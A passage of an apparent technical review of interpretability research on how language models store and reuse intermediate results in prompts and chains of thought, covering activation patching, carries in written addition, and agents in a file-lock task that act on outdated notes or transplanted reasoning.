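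That 21 could have come from a stored result, a stored 20, or a stored instruction to look at c. When the researchers also blocked attention to "c=20", the rate fell to zero. The transplanted states therefore encoded which line to look up, not the number on that line.

When all four assignments were hidden and b was 22 in the donor, the unmodified Llama model gave the donor's answer, 23, in only 12% of cases, while trained readers gave it in about half. The unmodified Mistral-7B gave it in 19%, so its states may supply the value directly to a small extent.

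Most of this record is stored at a single token, the b in "a = b + 1", in layers 12 to 15 of Llama's 32. In a related test on the unmodified model, overwriting the record in those layers lowered accuracy by 75 percentage points. In about half of the problems, the model then added 1 to the old value of a, as if the line had read "a = a + 1". Further transplants suggest that the address consists mainly of the variable's name and the position of its line, with the value contributing less.

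The trained readers took their information from the same token. When asked for b, they gave the donor's value of b, and when asked for a, they gave that value plus 1. The record thus seems to contain the operand, with the reader doing the addition when asked for the sum. Merin's clamp was designed to distinguish a finished result from a copy of a number that goes into it.

Wu and Shomali acknowledge that a trained reader may compute something new instead of exposing what is stored. Readers trained on values from 10 to 25 also mostly failed when the answer lay between 30 and 45.

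### Why following a pointer is a separate case

When the unmodified model answers 19, it follows a pointer to "b=18", takes the 18 from the visible text, and adds 1 at the end. Only the pointer, a record of which line the operation refers to, comes from earlier processing. This isn't plain read-back, because the text never states the 19. Recomputation doesn't describe it well either, because nothing suggests that the model had worked out the 19 before, and it reuses the pointer instead of starting afresh from the text of the operation.

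In the running example, the chain repeats "A=1+B" just before the model writes "A=1+5". The states of the B in "A=1+B" may contain the 5 from "B=5", or only a pointer, meaning the information that B's value is in that equation. Changing the earlier "B=5" to "B=8" would lead the model to write 8 in either case. Patching in the states of "A=1+B" from a donor run in which B is 7 would distinguish the two, because the model would write 7 if the states contain the number, but would still write the recipient's 5 if they contain a pointer.

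Kudo and colleagues tested this patch along with others, and only the one to "B=5" had a strong effect. That result is consistent with a pointer, but equally consistent with the model ignoring the repeated equation.

Pointers also make successful patches harder to interpret. If donor and recipient contain the same numbers, as in the code task, a transplanted pointer produces the donor's answer without transferring any number. An experimenter who didn't block the line it points to would wrongly conclude that the states contained the answer.

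All this evidence concerns operations in a prompt, not reasoning steps the model wrote itself. Wu and Shomali came closest to testing such steps with GSM8K, where the writer processed a question together with a reference solution. The reader could not attend to the question or the solution's last line. On problems whose answer did not appear in the visible lines, a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 2% to between 20% and 23% after training.

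### Moving chain states into a direct answer

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, used chains that the models had written themselves. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B each of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions twice, once with an instruction to reason step by step and once with an instruction to give only the final number. They then took the hidden state of one chain token at one layer and inserted it at the same layer at the last token of the direct-answer prompt. The model then continued freely for up to 400 tokens.

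| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with a chain | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| Accuracy of direct answers | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| At least one patch gives the right answer | 99.5% | 99.7% |

The last row includes questions that the model got wrong with a chain. Llama's chain failed on 211 questions, and for 205 of them at least one state from the failed chain led to the right answer. Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that a single hidden state can encode enough information to solve a problem, even when the chain goes wrong.

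The figures near 100% count a question as solved if any patch works, and there are a great many patches. With 16 layers and a chain of 100 tokens, there are 1,600 for one question. If each had an independent chance $p$ of producing the right answer, the chance that at least one of $n$ succeeds would be

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

For $p=0.002$ and $n=1600$, this is 96%. Real patches aren't independent, but the calculation shows how little a near-perfect score requires.

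The success rates of individual patches are more informative. For Llama, they averaged 20% in the early layers and about 30% in the middle and late layers, well above the 8.7% for direct answers. On questions where the chain had failed, an average of 13% of patches succeeded, with a median of 8%. The patches therefore have a real effect, but a far smaller one than the 99.5% figure suggests.

Mehrafarin and colleagues also tested whether any disturbance would produce the right answer. They took the roughly 65,000 patches that had succeeded on 100 questions and replaced each inserted state with a random vector of the same length. Only 20.7% still gave the right answer, so the content of the state matters. But that is about 13,500 successes, or 135 per question on average. Although these may be concentrated on easy questions, a search through thousands of random vectors would probably solve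 many of the questions too, and the study doesn't report how many.

### A solution, or a prompt to start reasoning?

Because the question stays in the input throughout, a patch may work only by making the model write a new chain despite the instruction to answer at once, rather than by supplying a solution. The outputs from Llama suggest this. With a patch, the model was right in 62.5% of cases when it wrote a full solution, but in only 10.8% when it wrote just a final answer, barely more often than without a patch.

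The most effective states also came from places where a finished result is unlikely to be. Patches from verbs succeeded in 42% of cases, compared with 19% for the results of calculations and 13% for operands. States from the first quarter of the chain worked better than those from the last quarter. Patching from a single early location, the same for every question, was enough to solve about 80% of questions when the model had room to write. This is close to the 84.6% that Llama achieved with an ordinary chain, as one would expect if the patch simply started such a chain.

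In one recovered answer, Imma has three cats and feeds each of them 60 grams of food twice a day, and the question is how long 720 grams will last. The original chain left out the number of cats and answered six days. Mehrafarin and colleagues inserted the state of "need", the token at position 13 in that chain. The model then wrote that it had to find how long the food would last "for 3 cats", and correctly answered two days. The number of cats is in the question, so the model may well have solved the problem again from there, without the earlier mistake. Generating several new unpatched chains for the failed questions would have shown how often a second attempt succeeds.

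The original run may not have used the information that can be recovered from its states. A failed chain ended in a wrong answer despite whatever its states contained, and the experiment patches the state into a different position under a different instruction. The experiment shows what a model can do with a chain's states, as training a reader does in the boxes task, but it doesn't show what information later steps of that chain used from them.

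*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) builds on this finding. For each question, it derives a direction in the hidden states by comparing states whose patches succeeded with states from the same chain whose patches failed. If a patch can succeed just by making the model start a new chain, that direction may partly encode the tendency to write out steps.

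### Carries in written addition

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) tried to change a written intermediate value by altering only its stored states. The value was the carry in column addition, the 0 or 1 that passes to the next column. The experiment used two versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, one from after supervised fine-tuning and one from after the reinforcement learning that completed its training.

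Dalton supplied the beginning of each solution in a fixed format. For 1237+2145, the line for the units would read:

"Units: 7 + 5 + carry 0 = 12; write 2 and carry 1"

With such a scratchpad, one can construct pairs of problems in which only the carry into one column matters. For example, the sum 1231+2141 also has a 2 in the units place but carries 0 into the tens. If an intervention transfers that 0 to the first problem, its tens digit should change from 8 to 7 and its other digits should stay the same.

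The first method was *distributed alignment search*, a form of clamp that uses training to find the directions, here those for the carry. Dalton trained it on 1,024 pairs, chose the settings on 256 more and tested it on 64 new pairs. The model gave exactly the predicted answer on one test pair (1.6%) for the earlier version and eight (12.5%) for the final one. The method had selected about half of the state's 4,096 dimensions, so the failures don't come from changing too little of the state at that position.

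Dalton then patched whole states at 31 layer boundaries, using spans of one, two or eight tokens. He compared these 93 combinations on only 16 problems, so the best one could easily have ranked first by luck. He therefore tested that combination on 64 new pairs, where it had essentially no effect on the tens or hundreds digit and never produced the full predicted answer.

The models may still use the written carry despite these failures. The scratchpad still contains "carry 1", and "7 + 5" and "12" imply the same carry, so the model could have gotten the original value from several places. The patch also replaced states only from layer 27 of 32 onward, by which point information about the carry may already have reached later tokens. Dalton lists the choice of location and a carry spread over many tokens or layers among the possible explanations.

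Dalton also tried the patches on solutions that the models had written freely. Of 128 pairs, only 15 had complete solutions with a clear boundary before the relevant column. In these solutions, the patches did favour the digit that the other carry implies, by 0.21 to 0.38 nats depending on the layer and versions. An effect of 0.29 nats multiplies the odds of that digit by about 1.3, which would seldom change the output. The effect on the complete answer was smaller, and most of its confidence intervals include zero. Dalton calls these results exploratory because the sample is small and the same method had failed its controlled test.

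Blocking attention to the text had a clearer effect. Hiding the sentence that applies a carry disrupted the relevant digit only slightly more than hiding a random sentence. When Dalton also hid the sentence before it, which usually states the carry, the final model's accuracy fell from 93% to 54%, compared with 79% when he hid two random sentences. The model evidently needed something from those sentences, but the block removes both the written digits and everything else stored at their positions, so it can't show which the model used. The block also disrupted other columns.

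## Agents whose notes go out of date

Corruption tests plant an error in the text, and that error may change how the model reasons. Experimenters can avoid this by leaving the model's correct note unaltered and having a later event make it out of date. Suppose the model correctly works out and writes "B=5", then receives a message that B has gone up by 1. In a later step, it will use 5 if it just reads back the note and 6 if it takes the whole text into account.

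The event also leaves the note's hidden states unchanged, because it comes after the note and tokens can attend only to earlier tokens. By contrast, Kang and colleagues found signs that a model marks an edited number as suspect in its early layers.

The design tests computation only if the event doesn't give the new value. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave Qwen3 models an outdated memory, for example that a meeting is in Room A, and a calendar entry that gave Room B. The 8B model never followed the plain version of the memory but always followed the version that looked most current. Both rooms were in the text, so the model could get the right answer by reading instead of computing.

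### The file-lock task

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, built a task in which the announcement leaves out the new value. A language model acts as an agent, repeatedly issuing a command and receiving a reply. It manages three log files and report.txt. Each file is either locked or unlocked, and is either in the /logs folder or in an archive. The agent has to archive every unlocked log file, never touch a locked file, and leave report.txt locked at the end.

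The first message lists all the locks. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job toggles the lock on a random file. The next message names the file but not its new state. If beta.log starts out locked and the job toggles its lock twice, it is locked again. To know this, the agent must combine three messages or use one of its eight turns to check the file.

All messages and commands stay in the prompt, so it always contains the operands. An agent is doing prompt re-derivation when it works out a lock from the messages alone, and read-back when it takes the lock from its own earlier text.

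Mouseli and Moayedi tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, each of which can reason before a command or answer directly, using the same weights. They also varied how much of the agent's earlier text stayed in the prompt: only its commands, its commands and the short replies around them, or all of these plus its full reasoning. The violation rate is the share of attempts to move or delete a file in /logs that targeted a locked file.

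| Before each command | Kept from earlier turns | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | Commands | 22.8% | 15.2% |
| Reasoning | Commands | 1.9% | 4.8% |
| Reasoning | Commands and replies | 2.3% | 3.7% |
| Reasoning | Commands, replies and reasoning | 1.4% | 3.4% |

### Generating reasoning and retaining it

The table separates two effects. For Qwen3-8B, they are

$$\Delta_{\text{gen}}=22.8-1.9=20.9,\qquad \Delta_{\text{ret}}=1.9-1.4=0.5$$

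percentage points. The first is the effect of generating reasoning when none of it stays in the prompt, and the second is the effect of retaining it when the agent reasons at every turn anyway. The second is too small to distinguish from zero. For Qwen3.5-9B, the effects are 10.4 and 1.4 points, with more uncertainty about their relative size.

Generating reasoning also lowered the rate in the other Qwen3 models that Mouseli and Moayedi tested, which ranged from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In that comparison, the rate fell by 20.5 points with the 8-billion-parameter model but by 11.5 with the 14-billion-parameter model, so the reduction may be even smaller in much larger models.

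An agent can have a small $\Delta_{\text{ret}}$ and still use its old reasoning. With that reasoning in the prompt, Qwen3-8B wrote about 3,600 characters of new reasoning per turn, compared with about 8,300 without it. It may have reused earlier results instead of working them out again. If those results were still correct, reusing them and recomputing them would lead to the same commands and therefore the same violation rate.

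Missed toggles don't account for most of the large $\Delta_{\text{gen}}$ either. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B committed 112 violations on log files. In 106 of them, the last written value for the file was "locked" and the job had not toggled the file since, so the agent tried to move the file even though it had the correct value in its prompt.

Keeping earlier text helped in other conditions. Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved decisions per model and varied the text kept from earlier turns. When the agent had to act without reasoning, adding the earlier replies and reasoning reduced violations from 21 to 5 for Qwen3-8B and from 39 to 5 for Qwen3.5-9B. Adding only the short replies had almost the same effect. Part of the improvement for Qwen3.5-9B came from acting less often, since it also made fewer safe moves of log files (24 instead of 40).

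In episodes with sixteen turns and seven toggles, retaining the full reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's violation rate from 4.6% to 1.7%, even though the model reasoned at every turn. Retaining the reasoning also raised Qwen3.5-9B's completion rate on the ordinary eight-turn task from 53% to 65%.

Results from other tasks are mixed. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found that retention raised Qwen3-8B's scores by about 3–5% on a benchmark of multi-turn tool use, and *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports consistent gains for MiniMax-M2. But *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) found that Qwen3.8-Flash scored lower with retention in three of four dialogue tasks.

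Wisznia, Groba Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Think or Remember*, found that dropping earlier reasoning can hurt or help an agent. It lowered four models' scores by 9 to 23 percentage points on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. But it raised the number of tasks that gpt-oss-20b solved in ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory, from 3 to 20 out of 88. Part of the difference may be because the state of the laboratory changes as the agent works, while the facts in HotpotQA don't, but the study did not test this.

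### When a correct note expires

To test directly whether models use old notes, Mouseli and Moayedi selected 150 decision points per model at which the model had correctly noted in an earlier reply whether a file was locked. They then compared two versions of the next message, one announcing a toggle of that file's lock, which made the note wrong, and one without the toggle. In half of the cases the toggle locked an unlocked file, and in the other half it unlocked a locked one.

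The table shows how often the agent moved the file, out of 75. Each cell gives the count without the toggle, then with it.

| Agent | Qwen3-8B, toggle locks | Qwen3-8B, toggle unlocks | Qwen3.5-9B, toggle locks | Qwen3.5-9B, toggle unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, commands kept | 10, 10 | 19, 16 | 32, 20 | 10, 10 |
| No reasoning, replies kept | 36, 31 | 3, 9 | 33, 17 | 0, 0 |
| Reasoning, replies kept | 52, 21 | 0, 19 | 40, 1 | 0, 8 |

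The *update sensitivity* summarises the response. It counts fewer moves after a locking toggle and more moves after an unlocking toggle as positive, and averages over all cases. For Qwen3-8B with its replies kept, it is

$$\frac{(36-31)+(9-3)}{150}=0.07$$

without current reasoning and

$$\frac{(52-21)+(19-0)}{150}=0.33$$

with it. The figures for Qwen3.5-9B are 0.11 and 0.31. None of these should be read as a share of the toggles that the agent took into account, because an agent can respond correctly without moving the file. After a locking toggle, for example, Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning often checked the file's lock.

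The clearest sign of read-back is in the second row. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 36 cases when the note was right and in 31 when the toggle had made it wrong. Without the note, it made only 10 such unsafe moves. The note evidently influenced the command, and the later toggle barely weakened that influence. For Qwen3.5-9B, keeping the notes did not increase unsafe moves after a locking toggle, so the evidence of harmful reuse comes from one model.

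It is less clear what the agent took from the note. The replies contain plans as well as lock values, and the agent may have followed a plan to move the file. Mouseli and Moayedi tested this on the 400 saved decisions by keeping only some sentences of the earlier replies. Keeping sentences with action words reduced violations more than keeping those that only gave a lock value, but the difference was clear only for Qwen3.5-9B.

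With reasoning, Qwen3-8B still moved the newly locked file in 21 cases, each time after concluding that the file was unlocked. This matches the old note, but the model may not have taken the value from it. In all 21 cases, the job had also toggled the same file earlier. If the opening message lists the file as locked, two toggles leave it locked, but an agent that treats them as one event concludes that it is unlocked. Because a lock has only two states, a mistake in fresh computation gives the same result as an outdated note. Using a number instead of a lock would make the two errors easier to tell apart.

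A further test supports this explanation. When Mouseli and Moayedi labelled each announcement with the command it followed, unsafe moves by the reasoning agent fell from 26 to 13 of 75. (The baseline is 26 rather than 21 because they reran the original wording, and long generations varied between runs.) The labels make it easier to see that two toggles are separate events, without revealing any lock values. The labels had no clear effect when Qwen3-8B didn't reason.

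In most cases, the researchers had added the announcement to a saved message themselves. Reasoning had a similar effect in the 23 Qwen3-8B cases and 41 Qwen3.5-9B cases where the toggle had occurred in the original run.

### Asking the agent about the lock

Mouseli and Moayedi also asked the models whether a file was locked. They recorded how much more likely "locked" was than "unlocked" as the next word, and scored this *state readout* by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen locked file has a higher readout than a randomly chosen unlocked one. The AUROC is 1 for a perfect readout, 0.5 for guessing, and below 0.5 if the answers tend to be the wrong way round.

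A corruption test on Qwen3-8B reversed every written statement of one file's lock state. For beta.log, this lowered the AUROC against the true state from 0.93 to 0.17. For alpha.log, the AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.24. The answer therefore depends on the written statements, but the test doesn't show whether the model reads the final state back from them or computes it from the opening value, because reversing the opening value also reverses the computed result. For example, a file that starts locked and is toggled once ends up unlocked, but if the opening value is changed to unlocked, the same computation gives locked.

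On unaltered prompts, Qwen3-8B without reasoning had an AUROC of 0.99 when the last written value was still current, but 0.28 when an odd number of toggles had made that value wrong, so it mostly repeated the old value. Its own reasoning raised the AUROC on outdated values to 0.77. For Qwen3.5-9B, the AUROC on outdated values was 0.56 with or without reasoning, which is close to guessing.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* that models gather the relevant information in parallel at the last token, once the question is clear, instead of updating a state step by step as they read. This may explain the weakness without reasoning, since the method seems poorly suited to a lock that depends on a sequence of toggles.

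A model that answers correctly about the current state may still not act suitably. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with personal facts that later messages made obsolete without directly contradicting them, as when a user says they cycle to work and later mentions a broken leg. On the simpler conflicts, Gemini-3.1-pro recognised the outdated fact 92% of the time when asked directly, but resisted only 30% of requests that took the old fact for granted. Its overall score of 55.2% was the highest of any ordinary model in the study.

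### Does the content of the reasoning matter?

Reasoning also gives the model more tokens to compute with, whatever they contain. Mouseli and Moayedi therefore took 400 saved prompts per model and inserted different texts before the command. The table shows the resulting violation rates.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49% | 40% |
| Dots, one for each token of the agent's own reasoning | 47% | 40% |
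| Reasoning from another episode | 82% | 40% |
| A correct table of every file's lock and location | 32% | 16% |
| The agent's own reasoning | 6% | 4% |

Each rate comes from only 25 to 128 attempts, but the advantage of the agent's own reasoning is too large to be due to chance. The dots had almost no effect, so the extra token positions alone don't explain the advantage.

The state-table control puts every correct value directly before the command, so the agent only has to read it. The state readout was then essentially perfect, yet the agents still tried to move files that the table listed as locked. With the table, Qwen3-8B also checked fewer files and moved more, so its violations rose from 21 to 32 even though the rate per attempt fell. Supplying the correct values evidently isn't enough, because the agent's own reasoning also connects them to the task's rules and settles on a command.

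### Acting on reasoning that contradicts the history

Mouseli and Moayedi tested whether the command follows the reasoning or the history, using pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one file started out locked. They had the model reason about each version separately, then swapped the reasoning between the two. In the first set of pairs, the job never toggled that file's lock. Given the reasoning for the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 45 of 114 pairs when the file was unlocked and in 43 when the history showed it was locked. Qwen3.5-9B moved it in 41 of 104 pairs in each case.

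The second set is a stronger test because the job toggled the file once, so the correct lock was the opposite of the written one. The table shows how many times the agent moved the file, and its columns give the file's actual state.

| Reasoning supplied | Qwen3-8B, locked | Qwen3-8B, unlocked | Qwen3.5-9B, locked | Qwen3.5-9B, unlocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 4 | 98 | 13 |
| Its own | 4 | 37 | 7 | 12 |
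| Written for the opposite version | 39 | 4 | 12 | 7 |

There were 122 pairs for Qwen3-8B and 303 for Qwen3.5-9B. Without reasoning, both models moved the file more often when it was locked, as if they had relied on the outdated initial value. Qwen3-8B mostly followed the file's current lock status when it used its own reasoning, but it moved the locked file 39 times when its reasoning was swapped.

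These results fit together if the model produces a command in two stages. It first uses the opening message and the toggle to work out the lock, and writes down a conclusion and a plan. It then reads that conclusion back when it issues the command. In an ordinary run, the history determines the command through the reasoning. In a swap, the model reads a conclusion drawn from a different history and doesn't work out the lock again before it acts. The same agent can therefore compute a value from the history and then act on a written conclusion that contradicts that history.

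The swap is less informative for Qwen3.5-9B after a toggle. Reasoning nearly eliminated its unsafe moves, but the model also rarely moved unlocked files, so the swap had little to reverse.

The swaps show whether the command follows the reasoning or the history when the two conflict, but the probabilities suggest that the history also has an effect. In the pairs without a toggle, swapping Qwen3-8B's reasoning changed the log-probability of the move by 9.7 to 15.7, depending on the history. Changing the history while keeping the reasoning changed it by 1.5 to 7.5, which was almost never enough to change the command.

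The command also seems to depend more on the plan than on the stated lock status. When Mouseli and Moayedi reversed only the explicit statements of the lock status in the model's own reasoning, the decision whether to move the file changed in just one pair. In one edited example, the reasoning listed alpha.log as "unlocked (don't touch)", which still included the conclusion drawn from the original value, and the agent left the file alone.

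Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found the same tendency in a different model and task. They had gpt-oss-20b navigate a grid and combined the prompt for one decision with partial reasoning from another. When forced to choose a move immediately, the model gave an average probability of 60–67% to the action associated with the transplanted reasoning and 13–17% to the action associated with the actual prompt.

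### What fresh computation can start from

In the stale-note test, a response based on the old value suggests that the agent reused its note. To respond with the new value, the agent must take the later event into account, but it may still have used the note. For example, if the note lists beta.log as unlocked and the latest message announces a toggle, the agent can read the note, apply the toggle to the recorded value and conclude that the file is locked.

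With the full history, the agent could also start from the opening message or its last check of the file and apply every toggle since then. Every starting point gives the same answer, so the design can show whether the agent acted on an old note or computed a new value, but not which inputs it used to compute it.

There is some evidence that Qwen3-8B builds on its notes. When it reasoned, keeping its earlier replies raised its update sensitivity from 0.19 to 0.33. The notes helped it respond to the event even though they had just become wrong, as one would expect if they saved it from reconstructing the earlier history. For Qwen3.5-9B, the increase was smaller and could be due to chance.

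Removing the messages before the note would leave it as the only record of the earlier lock, so an agent that still reached the new value would have to start from the note. Mouseli and Moayedi always left the full history in the prompt, and they expect that retained reasoning may matter more for agents that work with shortened or summarised histories. They studied only two fairly small models from one developer on a single task. How much agents rely on old notes rather than fresh computation could differ in larger models or in tasks where reconstructing the state takes more work.
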